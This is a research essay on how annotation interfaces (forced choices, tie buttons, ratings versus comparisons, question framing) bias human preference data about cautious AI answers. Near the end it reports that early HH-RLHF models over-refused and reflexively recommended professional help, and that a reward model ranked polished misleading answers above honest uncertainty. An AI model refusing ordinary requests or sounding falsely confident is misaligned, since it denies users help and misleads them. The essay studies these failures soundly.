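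The most direct evidence that forcing a choice can favour caution also comes from consumer research. Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar (2002), in *Coping with Ambivalence*, ran six studies in which they removed a neutral option. Without it, participants were more risk-averse and favoured whichever option was better on the more important attribute. These two effects can conflict for AI answers, because annotators who see the direct answer as the risky one should move towards the cautious answer, while those who think helpfulness matters most should move away from it. Annotators may also worry about giving a label that the developer will mark as wrong, in which case the risk-averse choice is whichever answer the developer seems to want.

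### How firm are annotators' judgements?

Repeated judgements give a rough idea of how many annotators are undecided. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who saw the same pairs again favoured the same answer 68% of the time. Suppose a share u of annotators are undecided and choose at random, repeating their choice half the time, while the rest always repeat theirs. The agreement rate is then 1 − u/2, which gives u = 0.64. With only 75 comparisons, u could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.85, and people can also change their minds for good reasons. Even so, u = 0.3 looks like a modest assumption.

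Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar contradictions in the PRISM ratings and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers paired near-duplicate items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

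The PRISM cases include 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical but the ratings still conflicted, by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. One participant, for example, rated the reply to a plain "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant at the time. In one that directly concerns caution, a participant rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers point out that a reader can see such an answer as properly balanced or as evasive. The participant's rating seems to have depended on which view came to mind.

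These cases are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They also come from absolute ratings, and someone who uses the scale differently from day to day can still pick the same winner every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering the survey questions Converse studied, and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences.

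In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at −0.65. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistent annotators were the ones without firm views, their presence made the labels more permissive, contrary to the idea that such people drift towards caution.

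Some of the correlation may come from the scale's upper limit, because an annotator who rates almost every prompt near 100 has less room to be inconsistent than one who uses the middle of the scale. PluriHarms also measures how harmful people think a request is, not which of two answers they prefer. The result is a reason not to assume that t is above 0.5 for cautious answers, but it doesn't show that t is below 0.5.

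Annotators' explanations are a poor guide to how firm their choices were. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this with choice blindness, a method in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice to see whether they notice. Fifty participants on Prolific compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, 200 in all, that page showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants detected only 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

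One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The next page showed the other answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. When participants didn't notice a swap, their explanations were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write.

The experiment does not establish that 91% of the choices were non-attitudes. The explanation page did not show the two answers side by side, so participants had to notice the swap from memory, and some probably trusted the page over their recollection. Some explanations also matched the original choice even though the participant had reported nothing wrong. Wu did not record which answers were more cautious, so the experiment cannot show the direction of any bias. It does suggest that asking annotators to justify their choices won't reliably separate firm choices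 from arbitrary ones.

Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score, and the smaller of his two reward models changed its preferred answer on 40% of pairs. Reversing the same share of clear pairs changed only 23%. Annotators are most likely to be undecided on close pairs, and the direction of their choices there matters because a consistent lean could do similar harm to a reward model.

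### What a tie click means

A tie button lets undecided annotators avoid picking an answer. If all of them used it and nobody else did, the remaining choices would give p directly and t would no longer matter, but both conditions are doubtful.

In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) tested the survey equivalent of a tie button in nine experiments across three household surveys. "No opinion" was most popular among the least educated respondents, among those who put little effort into their answers, and on questions late in the survey. Offering the option did not make the remaining opinions more consistent over time, as it should have if it had mainly removed answers from people with no real opinion. The researchers concluded that such options may not improve the data and may keep people from reporting real opinions they would have given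 if pressed.

Their doubts apply less to bias than to data quality. Suppose tired annotators click the longer answer when there is no tie button and click "tie" when there is one. The developer learns little about those annotators' views from the ties, but the ties also keep a preference for length from being recorded as a preference for caveats. However, the button can hide mild, genuine preferences, which are mostly what people have about caveats. Someone who slightly prefers an answer with a useful warning, for example, may click "tie" to save effort.

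*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes shared indifference, when several annotators all choose "tie", from disagreement, when they have opposite preferences. A forced choice can turn both into the same 50–50 split. The difference matters to developers because indifferent users will accept either answer, but when users disagree, half of them will dislike whichever answer the assistant gives.

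The largest collections of human ties come from the arena sites, where ties make up about 30 to 40% of votes. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a tie there means that the two models are equally good. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the prompts in 3,000 votes. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts than on others and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings had almost no relation to the chance of a tie. Rating systems also predicted later votes, including ties, slightly better (by 0.5 to 3% in relative terms) when they ignored earlier ties.

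*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties were more common when models were closely matched, with a correlation of −0.575 among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues' finding, but the two are compatible because Tang and colleagues studied single votes and this analysis averaged over hundreds. The closeness of two models can have a small effect on any one vote and still explain much of the variation in tie rates once the effects of individual prompts average out.

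Neither analysis covered caution. But if the prompt largely determines whether people declare a tie, u must vary a lot between prompts. On an easy factual question, a direct answer and one with caveats may contain the same fact, and most annotators could be undecided. A developer with many such prompts and no tie button would collect many clicks from undecided annotators.

A single tie button also can't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. The audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a fourth option, "both bad / cannot judge", next to A, B and tie, and told them not to force a preference between equivalent answers. Two refusals of a harmless request would belong under "both bad", but with only a tie button they would look the same as two equally good answers. The fourth option still doesn't separate answers the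 annotator found bad from answers the annotator couldn't judge, such as medical ones.

### Dropping, splitting and modelling ties

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties, so developers who collect them must decide how to handle them. Developers often drop them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team kept pairs in which one answer was clearly better and discarded pairs with similar answers, and that Anthropic has also removed weak preferences. Chatbot Arena instead counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024).

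A third way is to model them. The statistician Roger Davidson proposed the best-known model in 1970:

P(A wins) = exp(rA) / D

P(tie) = 2ν exp((rA + rB)/2) / D

D = exp(rA) + exp(rB) + 2ν exp((rA + rB)/2)

As before, rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. The new parameter ν (nu) controls how common ties are, and *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that its value differs between applications. At ν = 0 the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. At ν = 1, two equally good answers tie half the time. At the same ν, a score gap of 2 lowers the chance of a tie to 39%, and a gap of 4 lowers it to 21%.

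In Davidson's model, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins is exp(rA − rB), as in Bradley-Terry. So if the model is right, dropping the ties loses evidence about how close the two answers are, but it does not bias the estimated gap.

That evidence can matter a lot. Suppose 100 annotators compare the direct ibuprofen answer with the caveated one, and 10 prefer the direct answer, 20 prefer the caveated one and 70 declare a tie. The table shows the score gap in favour of the caveated answer under different treatments of the ties. The last column applies the idealised training formula at β = 5, starting from a model that gives each answer half the time.

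| Treatment of the 70 undecided annotators | Score gap | Caveated answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop their ties | 0.69 | 97% |
| Count each tie as half a win for each answer | 0.20 | 73% |
| Use Davidson's model with ν fixed at 1 | 0.40 | 88% |
| Force a choice, and they split evenly | 0.20 | 73% |
| Force a choice, and 70% of them pick the caveat | 0.80 | 98% |

The opinions are the same in every row, and only 20 of the 100 annotators wanted the caveat. Dropping the ties favors caution almost as much here as a forced choice with a strong lean, because it counts only the 30 people who had a preference. A tie button therefore helps only if the developer uses the ties. If the developer drops them, the button can give a worse result than a forced choice in which annotators with no preference would have guessed evenly.

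Dropping ties also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recalculated its arena margins with ties counted as half-votes. The margins between closely matched models stayed small, and detecting them would still take thousands of judgements. The paper calls the figures without ties a best case.

Liu and colleagues studied what happens when developers force annotators to choose and then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the choices. They used Rao and Kupper's older model, in which a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. Assuming that undecided annotators choose at random (t = 0.5), they proved that the fitted score gap is always smaller than the true one. If equal answers tie half the time in their model, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.77, and the error never exceeds 0.51. For existing datasets without ties, they derived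 a correction that subtracts the error during training.

The correction depends on undecided annotators choosing each answer equally often. If they lean towards the cautious answer, the fitted gap also includes that lean, and the correction does not remove it. Liu and colleagues could not check this assumption on people because datasets with human-labelled ties were scarce, so they had language models label the ties in their experiments.

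### Training on ties

Most recent work on ties uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Chen, Yang and colleagues added closely matched pairs to the training data for translation and summarisation. Ordinary DPO, which has to treat one answer in each pair as the winner, did worse with these pairs than without them. Versions of DPO built on the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models could use the same pairs as ties without losing performance. The ties also kept the trained model closer to its starting point, which should limit how much training exaggerates small differences, including those in caution.

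The closely matched pairs, however, came from automatic scores rather than from people clicking "tie". *PLC-DPO* (2026) tested its method partly on human ties. The method estimates the probability that each pair is really a tie and weakens the training signal accordingly. When the researchers replaced 30% of the pairs in a training set with exact ties, the method scored 68.5 and a rival method scored 51.6. On MultiPref, the average estimated tie probability was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs with disagreement and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie. These averages are in the right order, but they differ so little that the method could hardly pick out individual human ties.

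Ties can also serve as a treatment for a bias that is already in the data. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, proposed tie training as a remedy for a learned preference for length or flattery. The developer constructs pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the unwanted feature, and labels each answer the winner half the time. If m is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, the loss on such a pair is

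−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). The loss is smallest when m is zero. So training pushes the two scores together, and pushes harder the further apart they are. A tie on which the model is already indifferent has no effect.

Some ties are therefore more useful for training than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) chose the ties on which the model's scores differed most. In one test, a small Llama model recommended hotels after training on data in which irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, correlated with quality. The researchers then reversed that relationship. With 500 ties chosen by their rule, the model picked the better hotel 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second test, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis in safe and unsafe answers, accuracy was 68.4% with the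 selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

To apply the method to caution, a developer would pair an answer with the same answer plus a pointless caveat, but it is hard to know which caveats are pointless. Unlike removing an emoji, removing the warning about stomach ulcers makes the ibuprofen answer worse for some readers. If the developer labelled such pairs as ties, training would teach the model that useful warnings have no value. Annotators' tie clicks could help the developer select pairs, provided the annotators had read both answers and knew enough to judge the warning.

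### Measuring how the undecided choose

None of these studies measured t for cautious answers. Liu and colleagues assumed it was 0.5, and results from consumer research and from PluriHarms point in opposite directions.

A developer could estimate it by showing the same pairs to two comparable groups, one with a tie button and one without. The first group gives u and p, the second gives P, and

t = (P − (1 − u)p) / u

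With the numbers from the first example, the estimate is (0.56 − 0.35) / 0.3 = 0.7. Dividing by u magnifies errors, so the estimate needs a fairly large sample. With 1,000 independent judgements on each screen, the 95% interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.84, which would rule out 50/50 guessing. The estimate would still be wrong if some annotators had a preference but pressed the tie button because they didn't bother to report it.

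The other design needs only one group. Liu and colleagues describe it as a thought experiment. Annotators first choose between A, B and a tie, and those who choose a tie then say which answer they would pick if they had to. The second question measures t directly, and with 300 ties the estimate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. But annotators who have just called two answers equal may think harder about the follow-up question than they would about an ordinary forced choice.

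## Does seeing two answers side by side change what annotators weigh?

A tie button only helps annotators who have no preference. The rest still have to weigh a caveat's extra safety against the extra reading, and they may weigh them differently when they see two answers instead of one. Research on choice suggests two reasons. People choosing between options tend to favour the one that is better on the most important attribute, and people who see options side by side notice differences they would miss if they saw each one alone.

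### Lives against money

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, first published in 1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people about two road-safety programmes for Israel, where traffic accidents were killing about 600 people a year.

| Programme | Expected casualties per year | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

One group chose between the programmes, and about two thirds picked X, which saves more lives. Another group did a matching task, in which they saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive.

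Suppose someone in the second group sees everything except the cost of X and writes $40 million. That person thinks 70 fewer casualties are worth an extra $28 million. X really costs $43 million more than Y, so the answer implies a preference for Y. By this measure, fewer than one person in twenty preferred X.

This is the prominence effect, in which people give the more important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching. The usual explanation is that a choice lets people avoid the trade-off. They can pick the programme that is better on the attribute that matters most and defend the decision easily, since few people want to argue for money over lives. Matching makes them fill in a number, so they have to decide how much money the difference in lives is worth. The same trade-off produced opposite majorities in the two tasks, and neither task shows what people truly prefer.

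### Is safety the prominent attribute?

Now apply this to a cautious answer that is 3 points safer than the direct one and 2 points less helpful. If annotators weigh the two qualities and add them up, then

logit P(cautious answer wins) = 3 × (weight of safety) − 2 × (weight of helpfulness)

With weights of 0.4 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, the two terms cancel and annotators prefer the cautious answer half the time. If choosing between answers changes both weights to 0.5, the log-odds rise to 0.5 and annotators prefer the cautious answer 62% of the time. The interface bias would then be +0.5 relative to a task where annotators used the original weights.

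This prediction holds only if annotators see safety as the prominent attribute. If they see helpfulness that way, choosing might shift the weights to 0.3 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, and the cautious answer would win only 38% of the time (log-odds of −0.5). PRISM participants rated safety as less important to them than helpfulness or factuality. Annotators probably put safety first for a question about mixing medicines but hardly think of it for a request to shorten an email. So the prominence effect could make them more cautious on some prompts and less cautious on others.

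Matching also differs from rating, because a person doing a matching task sees both options and works out a trade-off, while a person rating one answer has no second answer to weigh it against. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) makes this objection to using prominence to explain differences between judging options together and separately. The prediction that safety counts for more in a comparison than in a rating therefore extends the 1988 result to a task it did not cover.

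One study that Hsee discusses does fit the extension. In 1993, Irwin and colleagues asked people what they would pay for cleaner air in Denver and for a better video recorder. People who considered both offered more for the air, while people who considered them separately offered more for the recorder. Irwin and colleagues attributed this to prominence. Hsee suggests that people who see only one option are less sure what they ought to do, which leaves them freer to follow a less justifiable wish. Either explanation could apply to an annotator who enjoys a blunt answer on its own but feels obliged to pick the responsible one when they see both.

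### What a single dictionary hides

Hsee's own explanation does not depend on which attribute matters most. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and to say what they would pay. Some saw one dictionary and others saw two. The website Read the Sequences gives the average offers:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
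| Condition | Like new | Torn cover |
| Offer from people who saw only this one | $24 | $20 |
| Offer from people who saw both | $19 | $27 |

The difference between the separate offers was only suggestive (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole was clear. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so those who saw one dictionary went by the cover. Those who saw both could tell that B had twice as many entries. Hsee calls an attribute hard to evaluate if people can't tell how good a value is without comparing it to another. He hypothesizes that such attributes gain influence when people judge options jointly, while easy-to-evaluate ones lose some.

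Another experiment, with 202 students, tested this by changing what people knew. It used two CD players, one with less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) and the other with room for more discs (20 against 5). Students who saw both offered more for the player with the better sound, but students who saw only one offered more if it was the player with the larger capacity. Hsee then told other students that distortion ranged from 0.002% to 0.012% on most players. These students offered more for the player with the better sound whether they saw one or both. Sound quality was presumably just as important as before, so a general preference for the prominent attribute can't explain why the reversal disappeared.

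In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) showed how much ratings can depend on knowing the range of possible scores. Students rated a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar test. Among students who knew nothing about the test, the average rating rose only from 5.1 to 5.8 as the score rose from 1,100 to 1,400. Among those who knew the best and worst possible scores, the average rose from 3.0 to 8.3.

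Annotators who have read thousands of AI answers know how long and detailed answers usually are, so they have this kind of background knowledge. New crowdworkers may lack it. If the hypothesis holds for AI answers, switching from ratings to comparisons should change the judgements of new annotators more than those of experienced ones.

### Which differences does a second answer reveal?

Hsee and colleagues note that yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an accountant has a licence, are often easy to judge alone. A refusal is also easy to judge alone, because an annotator can see that the model hasn't helped. A warning is obvious when it's there, but an annotator may not notice that one is missing. Someone who reads only the direct ibuprofen answer, for example, may never think of stomach ulcers.

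Applied to AI answers, Hsee's reasoning gives these predictions:

| Feature | One answer on the screen | Two answers on the screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Easy to judge | Easy, and the other answer shows what it withheld |
| Missing warning | Easy to overlook | Obvious if the other answer has the warning |
| Length and detail | Hard to judge without a standard | Easy to see which answer has more |
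| Formatting | Visible, but with no standard | Easy to see which answer is tidier |
| Accuracy | Hard without knowledge of the subject | Still hard, though a contradiction may reveal an error |

Accuracy remains hard to judge because a comparison only helps if people know which direction is better. People know that less distortion is better. But if one answer says that ibuprofen is safe after wine and the other says it isn't, an annotator without medical knowledge learns only that one of them must be wrong. If both answers make the same mistake, comparing them doesn't help the annotator notice it.

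Seeing two answers side by side shows annotators which one has a warning, but not whether the user needs it. Annotators who can't judge that may treat the warning as a sign of extra care or as clutter.

The evaluability hypothesis predicts different effects for different forms of caution. An answer with caveats should do better in a comparison than when rated alone, if annotators welcome the added information. A refusal should not do better, because its main fault is obvious without a comparison, and the other answer makes it clearer what the refusal withholds. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* rated direct refusals near the bottom of the scale without seeing another answer, which left little room for a comparison to lower the ratings.

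It is less clear whether a shift towards caveats would be an error. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often compare options side by side when choosing but then experience only one. A chatbot user usually sees only one answer, and may never notice a difference in detail that decided the annotator's choice. But the comparison may also have taught the annotator something the user needs to know. For example, a missing warning about kidney disease matters even to a patient who doesn't notice that it is missing. The shift is an interface bias either way, but the comparison could still give the better label.

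### Rating and comparing the same AI answers

When a project replaces ratings with pairwise comparisons, annotators can go from seeing answers separately to seeing them together, and from giving scores to picking a winner. Hsee's dictionary experiment changed only whether people saw the options together, because everyone named a price. An experiment by Bazerman and colleagues, which Hsee and colleagues describe, also changed how people responded. One settlement of a dispute with a neighbour gave participants $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When participants compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they rated the settlements separately, 71% gave the equal one the higher rating.

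PRISM's participants could see several answers at once, so their ratings are not evidence of how people judge a single answer. Even when answers appear one at a time, a person who remembers the last answer is partly comparing the new one with it.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested both formats in *Peering Through Preferences*, using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the answers in pairs, with a tie option. The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences by checking which answer in each pair scored higher.

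Ratings and comparisons gave the same verdict on only 40.6% of pairs. Unrelated verdicts would have matched on about 33%, given how often each format produced ties and wins. One answer won in the ratings and the other in the comparisons on only 14.2% of pairs. In the other 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties were more common in the ratings (40.8%) than in the comparisons (30.9%), perhaps because the tie button on the comparison screen was labelled with an instruction to use it sparingly.

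Much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons may not come from the format. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting a pair as half a match when only one side called it a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. Format probably still has some effect, because the comparison between formats pooled three annotators on each side, which should have removed some of the noise. But the headline figure of about 60% inconsistency greatly overstates how much the format alone changed annotators' judgments.

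A third format comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing two answers, because annotators saw both but scored each on the same 1-to-7 scale used for separate ratings. When the researchers converted these scores into verdicts, 58% differed from the verdicts based on separate ratings. This fits Hsee's view that seeing the options together matters, but ordinary inconsistency could again explain much of the result.

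The annotators' explanations for one example suggest that those who rated the answers individually may have judged each against the instructions, while those who compared them judged them against each other. The model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, following a long list of rules, and both answers broke them. Two of the three annotators who compared the answers preferred the second, a longer story, and one of the two called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Those who rated the answers individually gave the first 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the second broke more of the rules.

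That example doesn't establish a general pattern. The paper's abstract gives a contrary example, in which annotators rated denser answers higher but favoured accuracy in comparisons. Length also did not gain the influence that the evaluability hypothesis would suggest. The preferred and rejected answers in the human comparisons both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length. However, Alpaca's answers were short, so there was less difference in length to notice. Bansal and colleagues did not sort the answers by caution, so it is unclear whether the reversals favoured caveats, refusals or neither.

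### Assertive wording and AI judges

The clearest difference between the formats comes from AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge answers from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. After each judge picked a winner, another model rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The rewritten answer overtook the original winner in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two side by side, but in only about 9% when they scored each answer separately. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

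The judges also rarely declared ties. On answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, they gave identical scores 85 to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons. A scale from 1 to 7 may be too coarse to register small differences, but that alone doesn't explain why the scores were stable. When Tripathi and colleagues took an answer that broke instructions and made it more assertive, judges scoring answers separately still identified it as the worse one, while the accuracy of the comparisons fell sharply.

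If people behaved in the same way, the effect would depend on how the caution was expressed. Comparisons would favour assertive answers over ones that say "probably", but a preference for wordiness would help answers with added caveats. The study did not add warnings, hedges or refusals to any answer.

It is also weak evidence about people. An AI judge that scores answers in separate calls can't remember the previous answer, as a human rater can. It also doesn't get tired or skim, and it sees text rather than a page layout. Its preference for assertive or wordy answers may come from its own training. AI judges also differ from people in how they use ties, though not always in the same direction. The models in this study almost never declared one, while GPT-3.5 did so in 47% of Bansal and colleagues' comparisons, against 31% for people. Part of GPT-3.5's figure arises because the researchers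 recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the answers. A bias that depends on turning near-ties into wins could therefore be much larger in one kind of judge than in another. AI judges are a particularly poor substitute for people on questions of caution, because those in Pasch's study were more lenient than users towards ethical refusals.

### Agreement and bias

Developers have good reasons to use comparisons anyway. *Why Does Comparative Preference Annotation Outperform Scalar Scoring for RLHF?*, an article by the annotation company Digital Divide Data, gives the usual ones. Annotators agree more often about which answer is better than about what score it deserves, and comparing answers doesn't require a personal scoring scale that differs between people or drifts during a long session. The company sells this kind of annotation, so it has an interest in the conclusion.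 It also cites a study as support without mentioning that the study's annotators were judging paintings.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. The experts first rated each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared the paintings in pairs, with a tie option. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when the researchers converted their ratings into verdicts on the same pairs.

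The experts used the rating scale differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. A developer who pooled these ratings could mistake a harsh rater for a bad answer. Subtracting each person's average would help with the difference in averages, and comparing only scores from the same person for the same prompt, as Chen and colleagues did with PRISM, also helps. Neither method corrects for changes in how a person uses the scale while they are working.

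The experts always rated the paintings first, so they knew them better by the time they compared them. Comparisons also took about 108 of the 115 hours of work, although Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. Experts judging art by established criteria may not resemble crowdworkers judging medical advice. Still, comparisons of AI answers are probably more consistent than ratings, particularly when annotators differ greatly in how they use the rating scale.

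But consistent choices can share a bias. If a cautious answer wins with probability P, the chance that two independent annotators pick the same answer is

agreement = P² + (1 − P)²

Suppose annotators would split evenly over a pair on a neutral screen, and another screen moves the split to 80–20 in favour of the cautious answer. The bias is ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39, and agreement rises from 50% to 68%. If annotators would instead have favoured the direct answer 80–20 on the neutral screen, the same bias moves the split to 50–50, and agreement falls from 68% to 50%. The same bias can raise or lower agreement, so a developer can't use agreement to choose the less biased format.

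Testing a model in the format that produced its training data can make its improvement look larger than it would in another format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to new prompts. People then judged the chosen answers against answers from an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over an unselected answer, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers individually, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer who trained with comparisons would therefore have measured a gain more than twice as large by testing with comparisons as by testing with ratings.

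## How do the question and the instructions change how caution is judged?

Annotators can judge the same pair of answers differently depending on what the developer asks them. In the earlier example of a safer but less helpful answer, the cautious answer won 38% of the time when annotators gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. If the developer asks another group to put safety first, and they reverse the weights, the cautious answer wins 82% of the time. This is a shift of +2.0 in log-odds, about five times the 0.41 in the ibuprofen example.

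Both groups may have answered the question they were asked correctly, so a shift like this isn't necessarily an error. It becomes a problem when a developer asks a narrow question, such as which answer is more harmful, and then trains an assistant as if annotators had said which answer was better overall. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2022 and published an account of it.

### Two tasks for Anthropic's crowdworkers

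*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the project that produced the HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked one to continue the conversation. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The core dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

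Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" themselves, because they wanted to test training methods rather than define those terms. They later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and agreed on only about 63%. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Loose definitions may explain part of the gap, but the two projects also differed in their workers, their prompts and whose choices they compared.

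Workers could also show how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic asked them to use the middle buttons, which marked the weakest preference, when two replies were equally helpful or unhelpful. It then discarded every comparison marked this way, so the middle buttons worked like a tie button whose results were thrown out.

For the helpfulness task, Anthropic did give workers extended instructions with worked examples, and these favoured some kinds of cautious answer. Anthropic wanted the assistant to be especially humble on important or sensitive questions and to encourage the user to seek expert advice. One model answer, on introducing a dog to a cat, ended by recommending a vet, breeder or trainer if serious problems arose, and Anthropic praised it for qualifying its advice. Anthropic also warned against irrelevant questions and chatter, and ranked a bare "I can't help" below a reply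 that admitted the same limit and then gave a rough estimate.

The call for humility probably had little effect, since Movva and colleagues found that these workers tended to reject uncertain or deflecting replies. Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, even though the extended instructions told them to be very suspicious of links. Their reward model also made three confident mistakes on a separate test, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Workers can reward humility over false confidence only if they notice that the confidence is false, and Anthropic didn't expect them to do much fact-checking.

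### Why a flat refusal scored well

Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little.

They first explain that harmlessness was easy to learn, because a model could score well on a red-teaming prompt just by recognising that the request was harmful and replying with something like "I can't answer that." Being helpful takes far more skill. When they plotted the scores, the model's harmlessness had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness was still within the usual range.

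The harm question also gave workers no reason to prefer a good refusal to a poor one. For example, a model asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi could give instructions, refuse flatly, or refuse while explaining the problem and suggesting that the user ask the neighbour for access. The question gave workers no reason to choose the third response over the second.

| Pair of replies | Which is more harmful? | Which is the better reply? |
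| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions or flat refusal | Instructions | Flat refusal |
| Instructions or explained refusal | Instructions | Explained refusal |
| Flat refusal or explained refusal | Neither | Explained refusal |

A model can learn how to refuse well only from the last pair. The harm question gives a worker no basis for choosing between the two answers, and pressing one of the middle buttons would have removed the pair from the training data.

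The way conversations continued made this worse. Workers continued from the more harmful reply, so red-teaming conversations tended to deteriorate. After the first turn, the data contained few cases in which the assistant had handled one harmful request well and then faced another. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. The model could learn from their data what to avoid, but the data contained hardly any examples of that skill.

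They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in the final stage of training, which did not change the labels. They proposed asking workers to choose the best reply in future. But in early trials, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful reply, and they made errors as a result.

### Is "which is worse?" just "which is better?" reversed?

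A well-known psychology experiment suggested that it can matter whether people are asked which of two replies is more harmful or which is less harmful, even though in principle the questions are equivalent because naming one reply also identifies the other.

Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, gave people pairs made up of an "enriched" option, which had strong advantages and strong drawbacks, and an "impoverished" option, which was unremarkable. In a problem about a custody case, 64% picked the enriched parent when asked which parent should get custody, and 55% picked the enriched parent when asked which should be denied it. Shafir argued that people look for advantages when they choose and for drawbacks when they reject, so an option with plenty of both can be picked under either question.

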